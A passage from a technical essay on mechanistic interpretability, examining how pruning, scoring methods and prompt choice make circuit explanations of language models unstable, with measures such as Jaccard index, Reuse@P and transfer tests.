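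Part of the difference in size may also come from the penalty on importances, which was 1.0 for the six-part graph and 0.09 for the 150-part one. A higher penalty pushes the optimiser to discard more parts. But the gap remains when the penalties are closer. On the prompt "< u , v >", where the model has to close the bracket after "v", the penalties were 0.1 and 0.05, and the graphs had 14 and 158 parts.

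On the bracket prompt, the intact model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the graph's layer 1 attention output parts from the full model lowers this to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same parts from the 158-part graph. The probability stayed at about 1.000 with the importances as masks, as if layer 1 attention did nothing, but fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks. Adversarial masks lower probabilities anyway, so the close match between 0.015 and 0.021 may be partly luck. The result of 1.000 is the more serious problem, because it would lead a researcher to dismiss parts that the model needs.

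Pruning can even find a circuit for something the model does not do. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) reports experiments on small transformers whose weights are mostly zero, which is supposed to make circuits easier to read. In one experiment, a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods," had to be continued with "when" if the name was a woman's and "is" if it was a man's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this nonsense task with over 95% accuracy, while the sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10. A commenter suggested that in a large enough graph, the search can remove important parts whose effects cancel in just the way that produces the desired answer. The search has still more freedom when the circuit has to work on only one prompt, rather than on a whole task as it did here.

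In a forum post about VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues say that their findings cast some doubt on most other methods for finding circuits. The doubt applies most directly to methods that choose which parts of the network to keep by optimising the output. Selecting heads and MLP blocks by a fixed rule leaves much less room to exploit cancellations. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* similarly guesses that attribution graphs should be more faithful when pruning does not directly optimise the output, but adds that someone should check this.

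### The princess and the prince

The model gives "his" a probability of 0.512 after "lost" in "The prince lost his crown". Bushnaq and colleagues again pruned in both ways. They found six parts when they used the importances as masks, and these were enough to produce "his" but had no robustness to attack. They found 160 parts when they used adversarial masks.

The two six-part graphs share no parts, but each has four that carry information from the noun to the position of "lost" and two that respond to the verb. The verb parts are in the third layer's MLP block for "princess" and in the first layer's for "prince". Someone who compared only these lists of parts might conclude that the model processes the verb differently after the two nouns.

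The large graphs are evidence against this. Of the 150 parts in the princess graph, 95 also appear at the same positions in the prince graph, including those in the pathway that detects the verb. In that pathway, the first-layer parts from the prince's short list feed the later parts from the princess's short list. For each prompt, pruning kept a different stretch of the pathway and discarded the other as unimportant. The short explanations therefore disagreed because of the pruning, not because the model handled the two prompts differently.

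The difference in gender is more substantial. The parts that carry femaleness do not appear in the large prince graph, as one would hope. The corresponding parts in the prince's short list are less specific, responding in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the prince's six parts, the model predicted "his". They suspect that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something contradicts it. Removing the femaleness pathway from the full model also makes it predict "his", which fits this idea.

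The two explanations conflict over the parts that each leaves out. If the princess's six parts were all that mattered, adding the prince's six would change nothing. But the prince's six favour "his" when they run alone, so the outcome of running all twelve depends on which pathway is stronger, as it did with A and B. The wrong answer on the princess prompt is not enough to show a conflict, because an explanation of why the model says "his" about a prince need not work for a princess, and this one contains nothing that would signal a princess.

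The obvious experiment is to run both prompts with the twelve parts together, but Bushnaq and colleagues report no such test in their study of the two prompts. Their attack on the princess's six parts shows that some selection of other parts makes the six fail, but this need not be the selection in the prince's graph. The full model doesn't settle the matter either. It contains all twelve parts and outputs "her", but it also contains everything that might counteract the prince's parts. The attack does show that the princess's short explanation is wrong about which parts are unimportant, whatever the twelve parts would do together.

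The large graphs still differ. They contain 215 distinct parts between them and share 95. Some of the other 120 must deal with the difference between a princess and a prince, but some may be there because of chance in the optimisation. Pruning the same prompt several times would help to tell these apart. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* shows how much repeated runs can differ. In a simplified version of the IOI task, a model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people. The pruning data contained only pairs of opposite gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The original model didn't rely on this rule, since it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data, 77 reached a good score.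 Many of the resulting circuits used only the opposite-gender rule, while others behaved quite differently on the same-gender prompts.

### How well the remedy works

Adversarial masks made the princess graph far more reliable, but even the 150-part graph fell to 0.443 under attack, below the model's 0.586. The 160-part prince graph fell to 0.383, against 0.512 in the model. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as a sign that both graphs still miss some of the relevant computation. The attacks used four steps, the same number as during pruning, so the graphs were not tested against stronger attacks.

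The researchers did try stronger attacks on the decomposition as a whole. They measured how far the masked model's output moved from the original while every important part stayed in place.

| Attack steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277\approx 10.8$. By 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than this uniform model because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens. All this damage comes from parts the method had marked as unimportant.

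Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. The tiny effects that an adversary could combine arise in networks with more circuits than neurons. Most of these circuits are idle on any one input, but each idle circuit still adds a little noise to the computation. Suppose there are 10,000 idle circuits, and each adds either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ at random. The noise mostly cancels, and its total is typically around $0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=1$. An adversary who removes all the negative contributions leaves a total of about $0.01\times 5{,}000=50$, which could easily change the output even though none of the idle circuits does anything useful on this input.

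The researchers concede that the idle circuits are not completely irrelevant, since they matter under a rare combination of removals. A description that omits them is therefore only mostly faithful, but the researchers consider this a good trade-off because it is much shorter.

To stop the attack from exploiting this noise, they make it use the same $r$ for a given subcomponent across a whole batch of texts. A mask that happens to fit the noise on one text should do little harm on the others. They compare this with removing a model's knowledge of biology, where someone would choose one set of parts to remove and want the model to behave normally on every other subject. If removing that set disrupted the output on one unrelated sentence, it would be a nuisance, but if it did so on many, the decomposition would be faulty.

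The attacks on the whole decomposition shared one mask across 128 texts of 512 tokens each, so a divergence of 40.2 is hard to attribute to noise on a few inputs. The princess graph had only one prompt, and the mask could fit that prompt exactly. In place of a shared mask, the researchers let the attack control only the parts that the general importance network had already marked as relevant to the prompt, and they set the others at random. Some of the drop from 0.586 to 0.443 could still be noise and some could be missing computation, but the two can't be separated from this figure alone.

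Their practical standard, that an explanation should survive the removals someone is likely to make, becomes more definite when the aim is to combine explanations, because the sets that have to work are then the unions of the parts named for several inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest improving their attack in a similar way, by concentrating on combinations of the parts that are important for other inputs in the same batch. An explanation that survived this attack would have passed something like a direct test of the union condition, without having to withstand every mask that an optimiser can find.

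Despite this robustness, the parts are not unique. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD several times with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.28 for the rank-one matrices, compared with 0.01 before training. Two teams using the same method could therefore explain the princess prompt with rather different parts. The researchers are unsure how much this matters, because a network may allow many equally faithful decompositions.

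### Mechanisms that are always in use

A commenter in the forum discussion had a different worry, that VPD looks for parts that matter on only a small share of tokens, while the most important mechanisms may be active on many. The commenter's examples were circuits for a deceptive character who tries not to get caught, and for reasoning that steers a story towards a happy ending. These circuits might be active fairly rarely while a model is first learning from text, but much more often after later training.

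The reply, in the discussion under the post by Bushnaq and colleagues, was that VPD can find parts that are constantly in use. In one attention layer, it captured the general behaviour of attending to the previous token with just two subcomponents, which are important on almost every token. But VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were in use at every position of every prompt. If two circuits are each idle some of the time, and not always at the same times, separating them lowers the training loss, so in theory VPD should be able to do it. The reply left open whether it could do so in practice for circuits that are active very often.

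## Measuring how far explanations agree across inputs

The *Jaccard index* of two sets is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union. It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. The large princess and prince graphs have an index of 95/215 = 0.44, while the six-part graphs of the same prompts have an index of 0, so the index depends on the pruning method as well as the network.

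An auditor with explanations for hundreds of inputs needs more than an agreement score for one pair. Researchers use several measures, which can give very different impressions of how far the same circuits agree.

### Four measures on four circuits

Suppose a model has 20 parts, and a researcher finds a circuit of four parts for each of four prompts.

| Prompt | Parts in its circuit |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
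| 2 | a, b, c, e |
| 3 | a, b, f, g |
| 4 | a, h, i, j |

Circuits 1 and 2 share three of their five distinct parts, so their Jaccard index is 0.6. Circuits 3 and 4 share one of seven, which gives 0.14. The average over all six pairs is 0.28.

This average doesn't show how many prompts share each part. If prompts 1 and 2 had the same circuit, and prompts 3 and 4 had another with no parts in common with the first, the average would be slightly higher, at 0.33, even though no part would appear on all four prompts. The Jaccard index is also symmetric, so it can't show whether one circuit works better on the other's inputs than the reverse. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports an index of 0.46 between the circuits for two variants of one task. When each circuit was tested on the other variant's inputs, one scored 54 percentage points below that variant's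 own circuit, while the other scored only 12 points below.

Li and Subramani start instead from a *consensus circuit*, the parts that appear in at least a chosen share $P$ of the per-input circuits. *Reuse@P* is the average share of a per-input circuit that the consensus circuit covers. If $C_i$ is the circuit for input $i$ and there are $n$ inputs,

$$S_P=\Big\{c:\ \frac{|\{i: c\in C_i\}|}{n}\ge P\Big\},\qquad \text{Reuse@}P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

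In the example, the results depend on the threshold:

| $P$ | Consensus circuit | Reuse@P |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | a, b, c | 56% |
| 75% | a, b | 44% |
| 100% | a | 25% |

At 50%, the consensus circuit covers three-quarters of circuits 1 and 2, half of circuit 3 and a quarter of circuit 4, an average of 56%.

At a low threshold, reuse can be high even when the circuits fall into separate groups. In the case with two unrelated pairs of prompts, each of the eight parts appears in half of the circuits. At $P=50\%$ the consensus circuit therefore contains all eight parts, and reuse is 100%. At $P=75\%$ it is empty, and reuse is 0%. A researcher who reported only the first figure would miss the two groups, which clustering the circuits would reveal.

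The *presence rate* of a part is the share of circuits that include it. A random part in the example has an expected presence rate of 4/20, or 20%. Parts a and b average 87.5%, which is 4.4 times as high. But this ratio can be large even for a part that seldom appears. If the model had 1,000 parts, the expected rate for a random part would be 0.4%, and part j, which appears in only one of the four circuits, would be 62 times as common as a random part.

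### Chance and circuit size

Two circuits can overlap by luck. If a researcher draws two random circuits of $k$ edges each from a model with $|E|$ edges, they share about $k^2/|E|$ edges, so their Jaccard index is about

$$\frac{k^2/|E|}{2k-k^2/|E|}=\frac{k}{2|E|-k}.$$

The same formula works for other kinds of parts. For the four circuits above, it gives 0.11. If the model had only the ten parts that appear in the table, the formula would give 0.25, and the observed average of 0.28 would hardly differ from chance.

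Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, built a correction for chance into the measure itself. Kuncheva's problem was similar: a procedure that selects useful input features may choose different ones when it runs on different samples of the data. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) gives the index for two sets of $k$ parts, out of $n$, that have $r$ in common:

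$$I_C=\frac{rn-k^2}{k(n-k)}.$$

The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. For the four circuits, it averages 0.27 in the model with 20 parts and 0.03 in the model with ten, although their average Jaccard index is 0.28 in both. For a single pair, Hanna et al. (2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*) use the hypergeometric distribution to calculate the probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one. Circuits 1 and 2 share three parts. The probability that two random circuits would share at least three is 1.3% in the larger model and 12% in the smaller.

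Pairs of IOI circuits that Mahale found in GPT-2 small under different settings had an average Jaccard index of 0.14. The model has 32,491 edges, so two random circuits of 200 edges, the median size of Mahale's circuits, would have an index of about 0.003. The average is about 45 times as high, but Mahale doesn't consider this strong agreement, since half of all pairs had an index of 0.04 or less. The multiple is also rough because the circuits varied in size. Some had 10,000 edges, and two random circuits of that size would have an index of 0.18, which is above the 0.14 average.

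Mixing circuits of different sizes can reverse a comparison. Mahale counted how often two circuits led to different statements. Across all sizes, the statements differed for 73% of pairs of real circuits and 68% of pairs of random ones, so the real circuits looked less stable than random sets of edges. But random circuits of 1,000 or more edges touch every head and MLP block, so they all lead to the same statement, which lowers the random figure. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27% of real pairs and 42% of random pairs.

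The baseline should also match the kinds of components a method tends to choose. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of its components by EAP-IG score, the circuit for an addition problem contained on average 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 heads. Two random sets of 24 components would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05. But two sets of 24 MLP blocks, chosen from 26, must share at least 22, which gives an index of about 0.85 or higher. So if a method ranks nearly all the MLP blocks above nearly all the heads, its circuits are almost guaranteed to agree.

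Repeated draws of similar inputs offer another baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured how much circuits for the same task overlap when they come from different draws of one kind of input, and when they come from different kinds of input. The Jaccard index for the attention parts was higher within a kind, but only by 0.014–0.042. A researcher who finds only one circuit for each kind could easily mistake variation between draws for an effect of the kind of input.

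Circuits for different inputs can overlap much more than chance without sharing any structure specific to the task. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes 200 circuits in GPT-2 Large, each for a different fact. Across all 19,900 pairs, the circuits overlapped much more than random sets of the same sizes, which the paper takes as evidence of structure that different facts share. But a part that the model needs for every sentence would also appear in all 200 circuits, even if it had nothing to do with recalling facts. Ruling this out requires a comparison with circuits for other tasks.

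### Parts that serve every task

Li and Subramani made this comparison for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the Easy and Challenge sections of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They used five models of roughly 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each model and task, they found circuits for 1,000 examples and tested the resulting consensus circuit on 200 others. They did this first with heads and MLP blocks as the parts, then with the single neurons inside the MLP blocks. They scored the parts with both EAP-IG and a related method, relevance patching (RelP).

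With the top 10% of parts and $P=50\%$, median reuse under EAP-IG was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. A typical example's circuit therefore shares nearly nine-tenths of its heads and blocks with the consensus circuit, but only about one in 25 of its neurons. The neuron figure is still above chance, because if each circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in 500 of 1,000 circuits, and reuse would be zero.

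Stricter thresholds reduce the agreement. Mean component reuse fell to 60.8% at $P=85\%$ and to 38.5% at $P=100\%$, where a component has to appear in all 1,000 circuits. Neuron reuse was effectively zero by $P=85\%$.

#### Do the recurring parts matter?

A part can appear in most circuits without making much difference to the answers. To test this, Li and Subramani set every part of a consensus circuit to zero and measured the model's accuracy. Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so they also removed a random control set of the same size from the rest of the model. They define

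$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without the control set}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}.$$

If a model's accuracy falls from 100% to 80% without the control set and to 20% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.6.

To test whether a circuit is specific to its task, they also removed the circuits of the other tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ when the circuit for task $B$ is removed. The *specificity gap* for task $A$ is $\Delta_A^A$ minus the average of $\Delta_A^B$ over the other five tasks. A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit reduces accuracy on task $A$ about as much, on average, as removing task $A$'s own circuit.

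| Top 10% of parts, $P=50\%$ | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

When circuits are found with EAP-IG, removing another task's component circuit hurts a task about as much as removing its own, but removing another task's neuron circuit hurts it far less. Li and Subramani found the same contrast when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. The gap between the effects of removing a task's own circuit and another task's was then 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

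The necessity of 0.56 for components is less certain. Li and Subramani intended the control set to have the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. But the EAP-IG consensus circuit for addition contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, so too few remain outside it for a matching control set. Some of the extra damage from removing the circuit may come from losing so many MLP blocks. The 0.56 is also an average. On Boolean logic, components recurred across examples, but removing them did little more harm than removing the control set.

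#### Why component circuits are not specific

Component circuits for different tasks overlap heavily. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. In the two Gemma models, the index ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. For neuron circuits, the index never exceeded 0.19, except between the two ARC tasks, whose questions come from the same collection.

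To test whether the unshared parts of two tasks' component circuits are specific to one task, Li and Subramani removed only the components that appear in every example's circuit for one task but not in every example's circuit for the other. Only addition had exclusive components that mattered mainly to its own task. Removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. Each remaining task's exclusive components either mattered about as much to other tasks as to their own or mattered little to both.

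In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and 3 attention heads) belonged to the consensus circuits of all six tasks. One head attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Another put 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in IOI sentences, so it seems to find the words that matter in each task. An explanation that names this second head may be correct on every input, but it wouldn't distinguish how the model adds from how it picks a name. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may be a real property of the models, which could build many behaviours from a few general operations.

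Explanations of different inputs therefore agree on coarse parts partly because those parts serve every task. An MLP block has thousands of neurons, and some of them are likely to be useful for almost any input. Single neurons are more specific, but the ones that matter seldom recur across examples. An auditor who finds the same heads and blocks in 100 explanations has therefore learned little about whether the reason for the model's answer was the same each time. Finding different neurons in each explanation would not show that the reasons differed either, because Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each produce the same change in the answer.

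### Learned features and the course of training

Features from a sparse autoencoder might recur more often than neurons while remaining specific. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma 2 2B, which has publicly available trained autoencoders. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while components had at least 91% reuse on every task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Features were about as specific as neurons, with a gap of 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were roughly a tenth of the size of neuron circuits, which makes them easier to study, but they did not remove the trade-off between reuse and specificity in this one model. Autoencoders with four times as many features did not increase reuse on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them.

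On IOI, the model still answered every question correctly when Li and Subramani removed the 256 features in the consensus circuit. But when they removed the top 10% of features for each example separately, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, so its probability fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that determine the name vary from example to example. The separate sets were at least four times as large as the shared one, so size may account for some of the difference. Even so, the case illustrates a general weakness of consensus circuits, which keep what the prompts have in common and can discard whatever led the model to output "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another.

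High reuse doesn't require the model to be good at the task. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through ten checkpoints of its training on about 4 trillion tokens. At $P=95\%$, component reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task. It then declined, and for most of the main training run it was 7–19% on addition and at most 15% on ARC and the colour questions. The model's accuracy on these tasks stayed near chance throughout that run. The explanations may have agreed most early in training because few components had specialised by then.

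### Two methods, one example

Explanations can also differ because researchers score the components differently. RelP differs from EAP-IG mainly in how it calculates the gradient; for example, it treats the attention pattern as fixed. Li and Subramani compared the two methods' component scores on the same examples. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 means both methods put the components in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

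The consensus circuits differed too. For the same model and task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. The component figure is well below the 0.56 between the EAP-IG component circuits of two different tasks. Someone who compared only the lists of parts would therefore learn more about which method produced a circuit than about which task it was for.

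The methods may disagree partly because they estimate slightly different things. Li and Subramani calculated RelP's gradient on the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to restoring clean activations one at a time. EAP-IG uses the whole path between the clean and corrupted prompts. Restoring a redundant part can have a different effect from removing it, so both sets of scores could be accurate. But if a report only calls a component "important", readers can't tell which effect the researcher estimated.

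The problem is older than circuit research. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods that score input features. Of these, 21 had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

### Features that recur in concept graphs

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues found more agreement by looking at selected features instead of whole circuits. They built attribution graphs for concepts inside a model instead of for its next word. To detect each concept, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The graph for a prompt shows which transcoder features raised or lowered the probe's score. Such a graph can trace how a model recognises that a quotation is toxic, even when the model doesn't produce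 a toxic word.

Palit and colleagues studied toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B, with 100 prompts for each concept. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. They conclude that the graphs differ from prompt to prompt at the periphery but share a stable core.

The ratio is weaker evidence for a core than it appears. Palit and colleagues took the most strongly active features and chose those whose presence best predicted the scores on 100 prompts. A feature that rarely appears can't predict much across 100 prompts, so this procedure favours common features. A high ratio can also occur with a low presence rate, as in the example with 1,000 parts. Three of the most informative features for truthfulness were each active on only 14–21 of the 100 prompts.

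Whole graphs for truthfulness overlapped little with those for reasoning. The average Jaccard index was below 0.07 at every pair of layers, which Palit and colleagues say is within the low range they also saw between graphs for a single concept. By this measure, two prompts about the same concept may have graphs almost as different as two prompts about different concepts.

The most common features may not identify the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared on 87 of 100 prompts, but it was about equally active on positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues think it marks the text as a film review. In their analysis of toxicity, where the same feature appeared on about half of the prompts, they describe it as a detector of expletives and slurs. Film reviews seldom contain slurs, so at least one description must be wrong or incomplete.

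## Different explanations of the same computation

Two explanations can name different parts of a network even when the network computed its answers in the same way. The parts they name depend on the computation, but also on which prompts the search used and which of several equivalent parts it happened to keep.

### How a search ends up with different circuits

ACDC, a widely used automated method, builds a circuit by deleting edges. It works backwards from the output, testing each edge by replacing its activation with the value from a corrupted prompt. If the output hardly changes, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. Suppose edges P and Q carry the same information and either is enough to produce the output. If ACDC tests P first, it deletes P because Q still carries the information, and then keeps Q because no other edge does. If it had tested Q first, it would have kept P instead, so the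 order of testing can produce different circuits for the same network.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer. These heads work in parallel, so their order is arbitrary. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had 353 edges on average. Only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, while 608 appeared in at least one.

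The circuit found also depends on the choice of prompts, because an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small by patching them on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean, and it often exceeded the mean when they used EAP's gradient estimates instead. They then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, in which some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56.

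Some of this instability may come from noise that more prompts or better estimates would remove, so it doesn't prove that a network contains several equally good circuits. Toy networks avoid this problem because researchers can test every circuit in them. In the experiments that began with the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues also varied the width of the two hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so the toy results don't show how many valid explanations it would have.

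### Seventy-five circuits for one copying rule

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether different circuits in a language model do different things. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. It should output the target word next. The researchers drew the words for each prompt from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common. In a fifth condition, the control, they drew words in proportion to their frequency in the training text. The copying rule is the same in all five conditions, so differences between circuits can't come from differences in the task.

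The researchers used five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they ran ACDC three times on fresh prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits look specialised when judged by their edges. In the largest model, circuits for the rarest words kept 3.2% of the edges and those for the most common words kept 2.5%. When the researchers compared one circuit from each of the five conditions, only 27% of the edges appeared in all five.

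But circuits for the same band differed about as much. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. The circuits were still interchangeable in use. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on prompts from another draw averaged 99.0–101.7% of its accuracy on prompts from its own. In their work on variance, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling is above 0.8. None of the five Pythia models reached this level, even within a band. A low index is therefore a good reason to distrust the list of edges, but it is only weak evidence of several mechanisms.

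#### Running a circuit on other inputs

A *transfer test* checks whether a circuit found on one set of inputs still works on another. On average, the Pythia circuits were only 2–3 percentage points less accurate on the other conditions than on the one they were found on.

The average does not show that accuracy depended on the direction of transfer. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits for the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. The paper attributes this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. It also reports that the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models on another task, so the asymmetry does not seem to be a general effect of word frequency.

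The researchers also tested what each band's circuit adds to the edges that all five conditions share. If these additions are specialised, they should help mainly on their own band. *Transfer efficiency* measures this as

$$\text{TE}=\frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the band's own inputs}}.$$

An efficiency near 1 means the added edges help everywhere, and an efficiency near 0 means they help only on their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own inputs and 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. In the smallest, the gains were 12.2 and 9.9 points, an efficiency of 81%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1–3 points.

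The paper describes the added edges as found in only one condition, but there is some doubt about this. Elsewhere it reports that such edges contribute almost nothing to closing the gap between the shared edges and the full circuits, yet in all five models the gains from the added edges match that whole gap to two decimal places. The additions may therefore include edges that two, three or four conditions share, which would naturally help more than one band. If so, the test adds little to running the full circuits on other bands. The small loss of accuracy there is still good evidence against strong specialisation.

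#### The shared core

On their own, the edges common to all five conditions recover 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. But the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. This is consistent with a search that chooses among equivalent edges, because an edge slightly less useful on one band can drop out of that band's circuit while staying in most of the others.

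This kind of copying relies on heads that attend to the previous word and on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. As expected, the core also contains these heads. All 25 heads that showed the induction pattern in the largest model were in the part of the core shared by all five conditions.

A working core does not by itself prove that there is one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes a circuit found on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. This circuit worked on both tasks, but the circuit found for each task alone failed on the other. The case for a single mechanism in the copying task therefore also depends on the transfer of circuits that the researchers found separately.

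#### Swapping internal states

The researchers also tested the models without using the circuits. In an *interchange intervention*, they took the residual stream at the final position of one prompt and inserted it at the same position in another. If rare and common words have interchangeable internal states, the model should give the first prompt's answer even when the two prompts come from different bands. At the layer where this worked best, every model above 70 million parameters gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Whether the prompts came from the same band changed the success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

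This is weaker evidence about the computation than it first appears. The best layer was at or near the end of the network in all four models, and by then the model may have nearly finished choosing its answer. Swapping a finished answer would succeed even if the model had computed it differently for rare and common words. The experiment mainly shows that each model represents the answer the same way for both.

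#### Keeping edges or whole sources

A head or MLP block sends its output along many edges, and a circuit may include only one of them. In an *edge-level* test, only the edges in the circuit carry their normal activations. In a *source-level* test, all of a head or block's outgoing edges carry their normal activations if at least one of them is in the circuit. If the circuit includes one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, the source-level test restores all 100.

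In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. A researcher who used only the source-level test would conclude that the common edges were almost a complete explanation, and would miss that different sets of edges can supply what the common edges lack.

### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

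The tests found no difference between the bands, but this could have been because they were unable to detect one. To check, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a table it had memorised during training.

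Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different parts of the model in six of these seven. Removing the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not the memorised table, and removing the MLP blocks did the reverse.

The usual procedure then separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule transferred to each other almost perfectly and had a Jaccard index of 0.79. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and the additions from one rule's circuit did not help with the other (transfer efficiency was −6%, compared with 81–97% between word-frequency conditions).

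The control shows that the tests can detect two rules that use largely separate parts, but the tests might still miss two mechanisms in a pretrained model that share most of their edges. According to the paper, naturally occurring cases may be harder.

The transfer test could also miss small differences. It had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on a circuit's own band only if the advantage was at least 1.3–2.6 points, depending on the model. An advantage of 1.6–2.9 points appeared in all five models. It vanished when the researchers set the excluded activations to zero, but this also reduced the accuracy of the three larger models to near chance, which left little room for an advantage. When they used average activations instead, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, although transfer efficiency in the largest model fell to 66%.

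The circuits are also too coarse to show every kind of specialisation. ACDC keeps or deletes an edge at all token positions at once, so its circuits cannot show whether two bands use the same edge at different positions. The researchers found a slight but statistically significant difference of this kind. They did not test whether the bands use different features inside the same head or MLP block. The model also reaches its final answer later for rare words (78–90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61–72%). The claim of one mechanism therefore applies to the connections between components, not to every detail of the computation.

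Results were similar on a second task, in which the models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject when a nearer noun had the opposite number. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only one of the five models had a statistically significant advantage (1.9 points) on a circuit's own band.

Different circuits do not always behave alike, however. Mahale compared the behaviour of IOI circuits found in GPT-2 small under different published settings. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.015, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Mahale therefore rejects the idea that the searches found different forms of one mechanism. Unlike the Pythia experiments, this comparison varied the search method and the goal as well as the prompts, so some of the searches were designed to answer different questions. The result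 is still a reason to run a transfer test before treating two circuits as equivalent.

### Searching for a different circuit on purpose

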